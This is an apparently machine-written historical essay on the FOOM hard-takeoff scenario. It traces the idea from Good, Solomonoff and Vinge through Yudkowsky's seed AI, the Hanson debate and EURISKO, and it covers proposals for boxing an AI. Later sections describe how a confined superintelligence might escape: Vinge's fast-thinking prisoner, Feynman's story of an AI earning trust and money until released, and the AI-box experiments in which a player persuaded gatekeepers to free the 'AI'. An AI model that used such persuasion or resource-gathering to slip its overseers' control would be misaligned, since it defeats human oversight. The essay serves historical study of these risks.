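# The FOOM scenario of a sealed, self-improving AI: its history and who held it

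## What the scenario claims, and what counts as holding it

The FOOM scenario describes how artificial intelligence could overtake humanity very quickly. A few programmers build an AI on a computer in a sealed room, with no connection to the outside world. The AI programs well enough to improve its own code, and each improved version is better at making further improvements. Within days or hours it becomes a superintelligence, a mind much more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody outside the room notices until it is too late. "FOOM" is an informal word for this very fast rise and imitates a sound.

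People who argue about the risks of AI disagree about whether this could happen and whether anyone ever believed it would. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) recalled that "foom" scenarios were widely discussed a decade or two earlier and named Eliezer Yudkowsky as their chief advocate. In Byrnes's summary, a small team builds a system that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. Byrnes uses the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" to illustrate how little hardware the AI would need, and does not describe the box as sealed in this summary.

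Most of the argument took place in a small circle. Yudkowsky is a writer and AI theorist who mainly works on how to make a self-improving AI safe. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which dates from July 2000 according to a note in his *The Plan to Singularity*. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The circle used "singularity" to mean the upheaval that smarter-than-human minds would bring. By 2007 the institute could draw about 600 people to a conference on the singularity in San Francisco, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher, has been Yudkowsky's longest-standing critic on the subject.

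Hanson and Yudkowsky were already discussing the scenario in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for technological optimists (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). In *Two draft papers*, Hanson (2006) replied on the same list to Yudkowsky's draft chapter on AI risk. On SL4, a more technical email list, Yudkowsky (2002) replied to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Re: Seed AI milestones* about the different ways a program might modify itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they held their long debate in late 2008. Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009, and it now hosts his posts from that debate along with readers' comments.

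### Five separate claims

The story of the sealed room bundles together five claims:

1. Isolation: the AI improves without data, computing power or help from outside.
2. Locality: one AI or project outgrows the rest of the world.
3. Small scale: a few people with little hardware are enough.
4. Recursive self-improvement: the AI improves the very abilities it uses to make improvements.
5. Speed: the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence is too fast for people to respond, usually put at hours to weeks. The common name for this is a hard takeoff.

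Any of these claims can be true while others are false. People most often confuse recursive self-improvement with speed. In a comment on the 2008 posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky compares a self-improving AI to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered. If *y* is the distance (or the AI's ability), *t* is time and *m* is a constant, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows as e^(*mt*), doubling every 0.69/*m* units of time. With the same feedback loop, ability doubles about once a decade if *m* is 0.07 per year, which gives everyone time to react, but about once a day if *m* is 0.7 per day. Yudkowsky had further reasons for expecting the fast version, but someone can reject them and still accept the loop.

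A rapid gain in capability does not require the self-improvement loop either. Suppose human programmers find the right software when fast computers are already plentiful, a situation known as a hardware overhang. Their AI could leap ahead just by moving onto more machines, without rewriting any of its own code.

Small scale can even make locality less likely. If a superintelligence needed only a home computer and a short program, the program might leak, and thousands of people might have it by the end of the week. Locality is a claim about the gap between the leader and everyone else. Hanson's posts list factors that would widen that gap, such as early wins that make later wins easier, and factors that would narrow it, such as leaks of information and firms' need for one another's products. Yudkowsky at first objected to how Hanson had used the word "unfriendly" and to the post's title, "Friendliness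 Factors", which he thought would have been clearer as "Local vs. Global Takeoff". After Hanson reworded the sentence containing "unfriendly", Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors on the list and suggested more.

### Three kinds of isolation

Isolation needs a further division, because an AI can lack one kind of outside supply and have plenty of another.

An AI with no new data has only what its builders loaded before sealing it. That could be a whole library, which the AI could study indefinitely, but it could not look up anything else or run experiments in the world. An AI with no extra computing power has to stay on its original machine, so every gain must come from better software. An AI with no outside helpers or trade cannot hire anyone, buy anything, ask anyone a question or have others design new chips for it.

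Even the boxes that safety researchers have proposed usually don't isolate the AI completely. The AI typically has a text channel to a gatekeeper, the person who talks to it and can decide to release it. Whatever the gatekeeper types is new data, and some of it may help the AI.

A project can be secretive and still draw on the outside world. In November 2008 Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve those same tools, repeatedly, and to keep the main improvements to itself. It means to continue this "closed self-improvement process" until it can burst out and dominate most industries. UberTool is closed in that it releases very little. Nothing in Hanson's description stops it from buying computers, hiring engineers or reading journals, and it has millions to spend.

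Locality and isolation can each occur without the other. Suppose twelve people run an AI on one cluster in a rented building, with an ordinary internet connection. In the first week the AI reads every paper on machine learning it can find. In the second it earns money writing software and spends it on ten times as much computing power from cloud companies. In the third it pays contractors to carry out tests that it cannot do itself. By the end of the month it is far ahead of every other AI and is growing faster than the rest of the world put together. This AI meets the condition of locality but has none of the three kinds of isolation. If the twelve had disconnected it from the internet on the first morning, it would have been isolated, whether or not it went on to improve. Now suppose fifty laboratories each seal an AI in a basement, and all fifty improve at the same pace. Every one of them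 is isolated, but none outgrows the others.

In 2008, Yudkowsky used an example much like the rented cluster. Adding to Hanson's list of factors, he described one AI that takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defends it against other AIs. That AI gets its lead by taking resources from outside. So when a writer describes one machine pulling ahead of the world, that is evidence that the writer believed in locality, but separate evidence is needed to show a belief in isolation.

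### Five ways of standing to a claim

Whether a writer counts as holding a claim also depends on how the writer used it. The clearest case is asserting the claim as likely, as Yudkowsky did in 2008 with the claim about the shape of growth. He predicted that if an AI put much of its effort into improving itself, it would follow a curve "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". His prediction did not require the AI to be sealed off.

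Accepting that the scenario is possible is weaker than holding it, and readers at the time thought the two were being confused. Phil Goetz, who took part in the discussion, complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that FOOM was possible and then treated the arguments as proof that it was inevitable. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, so he accepted that it was possible. He said that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%", but this was Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's opinion, and "over 10%" covers everything from a serious worry to near certainty.

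A writer can also grant a claim for the sake of argument. Hanson, for example, described the company UberTool to ask what could persuade an investor that its plan had even a tiny chance. Similarly, the LessWrong essay *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* explores futures in which AI fails to take off, but states explicitly that it is not arguing that this will happen.

Proposing isolation as a safeguard is the mention of it most likely to mislead. Someone who recommends keeping an untested AI in a box is suggesting a precaution, not predicting that the AI will become superintelligent in there. They may believe nearly the opposite, that the AI would be much more dangerous with the internet to draw on.

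Finally, other people may attribute the claim to the writer. Under a December 2008 post by Yudkowsky, one reader objected that he seemed to expect an AI to sit in a cellar and think, with hardly any input, until it had a theory of everything and could take over the world. Another reader doubted that Yudkowsky expected an AI to need no observations at all, and thought his real view was that people greatly overestimate how many it would need. An attribution like the first can be accurate, but by itself it is evidence of how a reader understood Yudkowsky, and only his own words can confirm it.

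A person can take a different position on each of the five claims. For example, someone could consistently assert the claims about recursive self-improvement and speed, allow that a small team might be enough, and recommend isolation as a precaution.

### The word FOOM

Wiktionary gives the older meaning of *foom* as the sound of a muffled explosion, with a 1983 quotation in which two aeroplane engines burst into life. Its earliest quotation for the AI sense is from 2013, but the earliest use that can be found is in Hanson's Overcoming Bias post of 19 November 2008, titled "AI Go Foom". Hanson, a critic of the scenario, was trying to summarise Yudkowsky's position, and Yudkowsky answered in the comments with the sentence about "flat" and "FOOM". Hanson may not have coined the word, since the two had talked in person, the title reads like a catchphrase, and either of them (or someone else)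 may have been saying it for years.

By December Yudkowsky had shortened his prediction to "AI go FOOM". Under the post with that slogan, a reader asked what FOOM was and whether it was an acronym. Another replied that it meant extremely rapid self-improvement by an AI and was probably a sound effect. On the discussion page for LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, another reader who had assumed it was an acronym complained that all the participants used the word as if everyone knew it. LessWrong's glossary defines it as "Onomatopoetic vernacular for an intelligence explosion", which is the runaway rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design better machines. Yudkowsky once used FOOM for the end of that process, an AI far smarter than anything else around, which drew the objection that this was a level of ability rather than a rise.

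With the meaning this loose, it is worth checking which of the five claims people put into their short descriptions of FOOM.

| Description | Isolation | Locality | Small scale | Recursive self-improvement | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's statement of the disagreement in 2008, in Hanson and Yudkowsky | – | stated | – | – | stated |
| Foreword of 2013, in Hanson and Yudkowsky | – | – | – | stated | stated |
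| *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* | – | implied | – | stated | stated |
| Wiktionary | – | implied | – | – | stated |
| Byrnes | – | implied | stated | stated | stated |

The isolation column is empty, but short descriptions leave out a lot, so this doesn't show that nobody held the claim. It does mean that someone who predicted a FOOM, in the ordinary sense of the word, wasn't necessarily predicting that the AI would improve itself in isolation.

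The idea is much older than its nickname. When Hanson set out the disagreement in November 2008, Yudkowsky objected that he was getting too much credit. He wrote that he might try to describe a hard takeoff in more detail but was "hardly its inventor", and that the idea of an intelligence explosion had come from the mathematician I. J. Good.

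## From the intelligence explosion to seed AI, 1965 to 2008

### Good's machine and its teachers

The computing pioneer Alan Turing anticipated part of Good's idea in 1951, when he wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes this line and Turing's conclusion that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Turing had described ways for computers to learn and improve, and Good added the step on which the FOOM scenario depends, in which a machine designs a better machine. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He left open whether this would end in a utopia or in the extermination of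 the human race.

A few years later, Good (1962) explained in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* how such a machine might come about, with people involved at every step. The builders start with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they can probably match a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They train the machine much as parents bring up a child, by demonstration and by reward and punishment, and later by talking to it. Once it is educated, they explain to it how it is built and ask it to design a bigger and much more cost-effective machine.

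Good expected "an explosive development in science" from that point on. In a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever happened in any science, and he thought that fields such as medicine would make "giant strides every month". But he was describing the pace of science as a whole, and he gave no figure for how long one machine would need to go from human ability to far beyond it.

Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design the better machine that would replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". This is much what later writers meant by self-improvement, though a machine can become larger only if someone supplies the parts.

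Good thought there should eventually be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict, but he did not predict that one machine would outgrow the rest. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would confer, possibly by satellite, and decide to join up. His guess for the date was 1978. The volume's editor added in brackets at the end that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields, because they could get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

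The famous version of the argument is a single paragraph by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
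4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need make, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step nearly follows from the first two, but Good's definition compares the machine only with individual people. Computers are designed by teams, and a machine that beats each engineer in an industry might still be slower than the whole industry. The fourth step needs a further assumption. For an explosion, the design step has to repeat, and each new machine has to gain enough ability to handle the next design, which may be harder than the last. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, the improvements will slow and eventually stop. "Unquestionably" is a strong word for a claim that depends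 on this condition, and Good's paragraph gives no argument for the claim and no estimate of the rate.

In the last step, Good assumed that the machine would be in conversation with its makers, because it would have to tell them how to control it. He was probably thinking of the upbringing he had described in 1962, since he wrote the two pieces at almost the same time. According to his note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the first draft that April.

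Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of parts working at once, according to a collection of quotations from him. He asserted recursive self-improvement, mostly in the form of machines designing their successors, and expected it to be fast without saying how fast. He did not claim that a small machine could do it or that any machine could do it alone.

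### Solomonoff and Vinge

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on getting machines to infer general rules from data, closed the gap in Good's definition by measuring the machine against a whole profession. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out a series of milestones, beginning with a general theory of problem solving. Within five or ten years of that theory, he expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and a computer that could read almost any English text. A machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science would follow a few years later, then one as capable as the entire community of computer scientists, and finally one many times more capable.

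Self-improvement comes early in this sequence, before human-level ability, but the forecast depends little on it and mostly on money spent on computing. Solomonoff assumed that human computer scientists double computing power per dollar about every four years. Once artificial computer scientists are on sale, they speed up that research, which makes computing cheaper, so the same budget buys more of them. When there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the doubling time falls from four years to two.

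In Solomonoff's equations, the research community becomes infinitely large at a date that depends on the budget. If people spend each year the starting price of enough machines to match all human computer scientists, this takes under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven-year case.

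That was his main case. He guessed that ten thousand human-level machines would cost 100 million dollars by about 2025 and assumed spending of ten million a year. He also allowed about ten years to get from the first human-level machine to ten thousand, so the rise from one artificial scientist to a hundred times the profession's capacity would take roughly two decades. People would have plenty of warning, though he worried that they would use it badly. He compared the final stage to receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and digital computers in a single year.

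Solomonoff's machine depends on the outside world at every stage. It needs people to keep buying hardware and new kinds of chip to keep appearing, and he admitted that the expectation of new chips rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past". He also expected the machine that could read English to grow "very rapidly" in ability because it could use electronic databases all over the world. That reason for expecting rapid growth would not apply to an AI cut off from those databases. In an afterthought, he gave a reason to prefer one big machine to many small ones. Human scientists can share only what language lets them convey, while the parts of a single machine could share everything, so a machine *n* times as large should be much more than *n* times as productive.

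*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) came much closer to FOOM. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered the creation of minds greater than human ones essential. He expected progress to speed up once such minds drove it, and saw no reason why it should not include making still more intelligent minds in even less time.

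Vinge supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tries out solutions in the world itself, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. Of the arguments in these early texts, this one gives the most support to the idea of an AI that mostly sits and thinks. But the machine's simulations would be limited by what it knew about the world, and Vinge did not suggest that it could do without that knowledge.

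He went further than Good or Solomonoff on speed. He wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which might come "in the blink of an eye", and mentioned a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Bear in which the main changes take hours. He also wondered what would follow "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. He mostly qualified these statements with "perhaps". He did call it probable that the change would be faster than any earlier technical revolution, but that is a weaker claim than a rise within days. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* treated soft takeoffs, which take years, and hard takeoffs as separate scenarios to explore.

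Vinge also thought the event might surprise the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. That is close to the sealed-room story, but in the next sentence he added that if networks were widespread enough, it might seem as if all human artefacts had woken up at once.

The self-improving computer was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that building on human minds would very likely be easier than pure AI. He also expected many false starts in writing the software for a thinking machine, and therefore expected the machine to arrive only after hardware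 had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is an early form of the hardware overhang. He raised the idea of confining an AI only to argue that it was impractical.

Vinge said his prediction would fail if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing new hardware. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and there would be no runaway.

### The four-year series

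Yudkowsky wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* in 1996 and was still revising the essay five years later. It opens by asking what happens if computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs are doing the research (Yudkowsky, 2001). *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the next lines, in which Yudkowsky restates the two years first as two years of work and then as two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers experience them.

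The change of unit does everything. Suppose that AIs as fast as human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then move onto the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take only one year on the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

because each term is half the one before and the sum of such a series is twice its first term.

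| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed of thought afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times human |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 10th | about 34 hours | about 34 hours short of 4 years | 1,024 times |

The series contains infinitely many doublings, so on paper the AIs become infinitely fast after four years. Physical limits will end the speedup at some point, but even the tenth doubling takes less than two days. A modest assumption about computers can therefore lead to talk of days and hours, though only for the last doublings. For the first three years the AIs are at most four times as fast as people, and anyone paying attention would have noticed the change. Taken literally, the arithmetic describes a four-year rise from human speed, which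 is too slow for a hard takeoff in the usual sense.

It also leaves out manufacturing time. Thinking faster doesn't make a chip plant run faster, and a new generation of computers needs machines, materials and tests. If these take as long as before, the second doubling takes much longer than a year.

Yudkowsky came to much the same view. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, from late 2008, goes through the same model without naming his old essay, but with human researchers copied into software and a first doubling after eighteen months. He called his procedure "fully naive" and the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". To make the sums work, he had to assume that robots gave the researchers faster hands and eyes, and that all the customers and investors also ran on the new chips. The entire economy speeds up in this model, so no single AI pulls ahead and nothing is isolated.

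His main complaint was that the model deals only with faster minds. He pointed out that a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume but cannot do in four years what a human does in one. He thought the interesting part of an intelligence explosion was better-designed minds, which the series does not address.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's plan for getting better-designed minds was the seed AI, an initial program written by people and designed to understand and rewrite itself until it becomes superintelligent. The idea took shape in a series of long documents between about 1998 and 2002. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) based his guesses about life after Vinge's singularity on a much longer text called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. By 2001 the main statement of the theory was *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

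A seed AI is meant to work in a loop. The program studies a part of its own design, works out what the part is for, writes a better version and starts using it. If the new part helps with programming, the next round goes better. Good's explosion could start only once a machine surpassed every human designer, whereas a seed AI needs to be good only at improving itself and may be well below human level at most other tasks. That makes the start look easier, but the scenario then depends on whether skill at self-improvement carries over into general intelligence.

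The earliest plan for building a seed AI, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999 and 2000), was not especially secretive and included the idea of starting a whole AI industry. After the Singularity Institute was founded, Yudkowsky added a note that the industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not then plan to develop its AI by an open-source method. The idea of one small organisation building the AI by itself therefore replaced an earlier plan that would have involved a great many outsiders.

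In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to keep a seed AI benevolent. Near the beginning he wrote that "it is possible that AIs will improve enormously past the human level", and do so very quickly by human standards. At this point he called the rapid rise possible, not likely, and said that designers must see their task "against that background".

His reasons for expecting a rapid rise were self-improvement, the greater speed of transistors over neurons, and the ability to add computing power. An AI sealed on one machine cannot add computing power, so at least part of the rise he had in mind depended on hardware from outside. In the same passage he called it "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. He therefore told designers not to rely on a sealed room, even if they had one.

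In Yudkowsky's plan, as in Good's, people would keep teaching the AI after it was running. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that was sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including their intentions about its eventual independence from them, and that did not need explicit instructions for every situation. Ideally it would do the right thing even if all the programmers were wrong about what that was. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, a truly perfect AI would be clever enough to redesign itself along the lines of that book. The table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* lists sections on statements by the programmers to the AI, on teaching it what friendliness consists of, on a hardware "flight recorder", and on precautions, the last subtitled "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass".

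These documents are limited evidence of Yudkowsky's later opinions. On his website, he called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In 2006 he said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, although he stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods.

### EURISKO, a program that changed its own rules

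By then there had been an attempt at something like a seed AI. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, to search for new ideas in a given field. It could also use these rules to alter the rules themselves and propose new ones. Older programs had not got that far. As Solomonoff noted, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, to improve its own methods.

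According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post, EURISKO reportedly became world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. The wargame was Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

EURISKO did not take off, though. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that it had succeeded in several areas, but that Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good heuristics for itself. Lenat was still optimistic and was continuing the work. If Solomonoff was right, EURISKO could use its rules to get better results in a game but couldn't produce rules that made it much better at producing rules, which is the step recursive self-improvement depends on.

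In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explained this kind of failure with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. The friend is pleased to have used earnings to increase earnings, but their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. To get exponential growth, the friend would have to keep reinvesting the payments at a decent rate of return. Running a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) on itself is like buying the single bond, because the compiler becomes faster once and then stops improving. In the comments, Yudkowsky compared EURISKO to someone who had bought a few bonds but earned too little interest to buy many more.

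This fits the facts, but it describes the stall more than it explains why the returns were so low. Perhaps Lenat's rules were too crude, the computers of 1983 were too slow, or good rules are hard to find and get harder to find as the obvious ones run out. Only the third explanation would count against the FOOM scenario. It is hard to choose between them because Lenat never released the source code, and the 2009 post's author knew of nobody who had reproduced the results. The author spent half an hour with Lenat's detailed papers and still could not work out what the program's main loop looked like.

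EURISKO shows that a program can modify itself without a runaway following, and Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote in 2008 that most AIs would not suddenly shoot upwards, and that a self-improving process could be stuck "for a billion years" if its output was flat. That is the "flat" half of his prediction of "either flat … or FOOM". EURISKO cannot refute this prediction, because any program that stalls counts as having been below the threshold for FOOM, and nobody knew where that threshold was.

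He still objected to the proposal to rebuild the program. In the discussion of the post, he described EURISKO as the first step on a path of careless self-modification, in which people throw together whatever works until the AI is smart enough to FOOM. He did not think EURISKO itself had gone far enough along that path to be dangerous. He believed the safe route required precise self-modification, which first needed a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying.

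### The chapter of 2008 and its critics

Yudkowsky demanded precision because, as he summarised the argument on his website, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with, so the goals of the first such mind might determine the future. By 2006 he was working this argument into "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, and he circulated a draft on the mailing lists.

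Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was unhappy with the draft, partly because it used one of his proposals as an example of failure. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, argued that intelligence works by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and keeps what brings reward. His examples were evolution and science, where theories survive if their predictions agree with experiment. Such learners rely on mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas", and he could not see how anyone would prove that such a system would *never* violate some fixed principle. He thought the best one could hope for was a design more likely to be friendly.

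Hibbard's view, if right, weakened the safety plan but not the case for a takeoff. A system that improved itself through crazy ideas might still become superintelligent, but its makers would know less about what it would want afterwards. Although he didn't press the point, his view also creates a problem for isolation, because a learner that improves by testing its predictions needs something to test them on.

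Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a goal learned in training would keep its intended meaning as an AI became more intelligent. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that an AI should learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might come to count tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces as happy people. Hibbard found this inconsistent because it assumed an AI clever enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley from a human. In emails that Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary training set of three smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. The AI then becomes a superintelligence and encounters galaxies, nanofactories and smileys. It can easily tell a smiley from a smile, but however intelligent it is, it cannot work out from the new pictures which ones its programmers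 would have marked as good.

Hibbard replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to agree with the general human consensus if it was rewarded for doing so. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on one point, because an AI that can tell two things apart won't necessarily sort them as people want. Hibbard's answer also depends on people continuing to supply the reward, and they might not be able to keep up if the AI improved very quickly.

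Ben Goertzel, who was developing his own AI systems, was a friendlier critic. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He also wanted to build a program that improves itself, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to do it. They had discussed self-modification on SL4 in 2002, and by 2010 Goertzel was publicly rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI built without a proof of its safety would very probably end humanity.

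In the chapter, published in 2008, Yudkowsky was more definite about speed than in the 2001 passage. He again said that it was conservative to allow for very large jumps in intelligence, and that doing so would discourage people from building an AI they did not understand. But he added that he thought such jumps were probable in the real world, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He did not claim that the AI would be isolated. In the chapter's scenario, it gains power over the physical world by using the internet and having outside laboratories make things for it.

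## The box as a safety proposal

If an AI would gain its power through the internet and outside laboratories, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, an obvious precaution is to give it access to neither. People had been designing sealed rooms for dangerous technology long before then, and an influential early design was for nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom. Some would be able to copy themselves, so one that escaped might keep multiplying. So that people could still experiment with assemblers safely, Drexler proposed sealed laboratories, some as small as a thumb, whose walls would let information through but keep the assemblers in. He did not expect the walls to make the assemblers more powerful.

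Vinge reported in 1993 that Drexler also thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely use what they produced. Vinge himself called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to exchange only a little data with masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner gets more than 900 years of thinking during each of the masters' eight-hour working days. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get free. The prisoner in this example is an ordinary mind running fast, which Vinge considered the weaker kind of superhuman mind. He thought that a mind of better quality would be profoundly different.

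Drexler's other option was to build rules into the machine. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. The same objection applies to confinement, since a laboratory that seals its AI may lose to one that doesn't. But the prisoner in Vinge's example is already an educated adult when locked in. The example concerns whether a superhuman mind can be held, and leaves open whether a mind could become superhuman in confinement.

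In December 1998 Brian Atkins, who later helped to found the Singularity Institute, described a corporate version of the sealed room in an email discussion. A large company develops a superintelligence to defeat its business rivals and keeps it in a physically secure building with no link to the internet or any other computer. The staff who deal with it must follow very strict procedures. Atkins thought this should be enough. Another participant, Billy Brown, had already objected that nobody had ever made ordinary software perfectly secure, and that a superintelligence would need much more complicated software. He also pointed out that people would have to talk to the AI to find out what it was like. Brown had listed several problems in a quarter of an hour and assumed that a superintelligence would find many more.

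Security of this kind also uses up computing power. An AI that runs inside layers of protective software and is barred from using other machines over a network will be slower than the same AI without these restrictions. The precaution therefore slows the self-improvement that the FOOM scenario requires to be fast.

### The AI jail of 2001

Subscribers to SL4 returned to the subject in June 2001, in a thread called "Effective(?) AI Jail". Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia five months earlier, defended the jail. In his scenario, Yudkowsky has done his best to make a superintelligence friendly but may have made a mistake. An armed visitor with no key enters the box for thirty minutes, talks to the AI by keyboard, and threatens to fire eleven rounds into its processor.

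This arrangement is clever because the visitor has no key and so cannot release the AI, even if it persuades them to.

Carl Feynman replied on 15 June that it is easy to keep an AI locked up if nobody ever means to let it out. A useful jail also needs a way to release the prisoner, so somebody has to decide when. He told a story in which visitors to the AI each leave with something valuable, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks to be freed or does anything suspicious. But the visitors and the people they have helped want more, and some can offer a great deal of money. Even if the jailer refuses to release the AI, the board of directors, an employee with a backup tape or the government may do it. Soon the AI has billions of dollars and the trust of thousands of people, and nobody can undo the release if it turns out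 to be unfriendly.

Feynman pointed out that his story needed no "spooky mental control". He thought such control was possible, but others on the list did not, so he wanted an argument that worked without it. His argument also holds up against Wales's missing key, because the pressure falls on whoever has the key. It is weaker if the owner wants nothing from the AI, though such an owner would have little reason to build one. Feynman concluded that people should make the AI friendly to begin with rather than rely on a jail.

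Both men assumed that the boxed AI was already superintelligent, and neither discussed how it became so. In Feynman's story, it gains power over the world only after people have connected it to money, laboratories and followers.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky took the harder line that Feynman had avoided. He said various people had been telling him they would build an AI and not let it out until it convinced them it was friendly. He answered that the AI could get control of the people around it even if all the digital and physical security held. When they said they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say that would change their minds, he set up the AI-box experiments to show they were wrong.

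Yudkowsky (2002) announced the results on SL4 on 6 July, in *AI-Box Experiments*. The announcement opens with a dialogue between two people. The first proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The second agrees that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but says that a "transhuman" AI, one beyond human ability, would talk its way out. The first insists that they could always say no, and the second proposes a test. The two will meet in a private chat channel for at least two hours, with one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper does not release the AI, the person playing the AI pays ten dollars.

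Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for ten dollars, and against David McFadzean in July for twenty. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players had agreed on only two rules beforehand, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules and said he had followed those for the AI player in both games.

Under these rules the AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so typing the words by accident or because of a trick does not count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and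 both treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week.

The standard game has one gatekeeper, who alone can release the AI and may not consult friends or a committee. It therefore leaves out the arrangement Wales had defended a year earlier, in which the person who talks to the AI cannot free it. Yudkowsky listed versions with several gatekeepers as ideas for other people to try, and said he didn't have time for anything so complicated.

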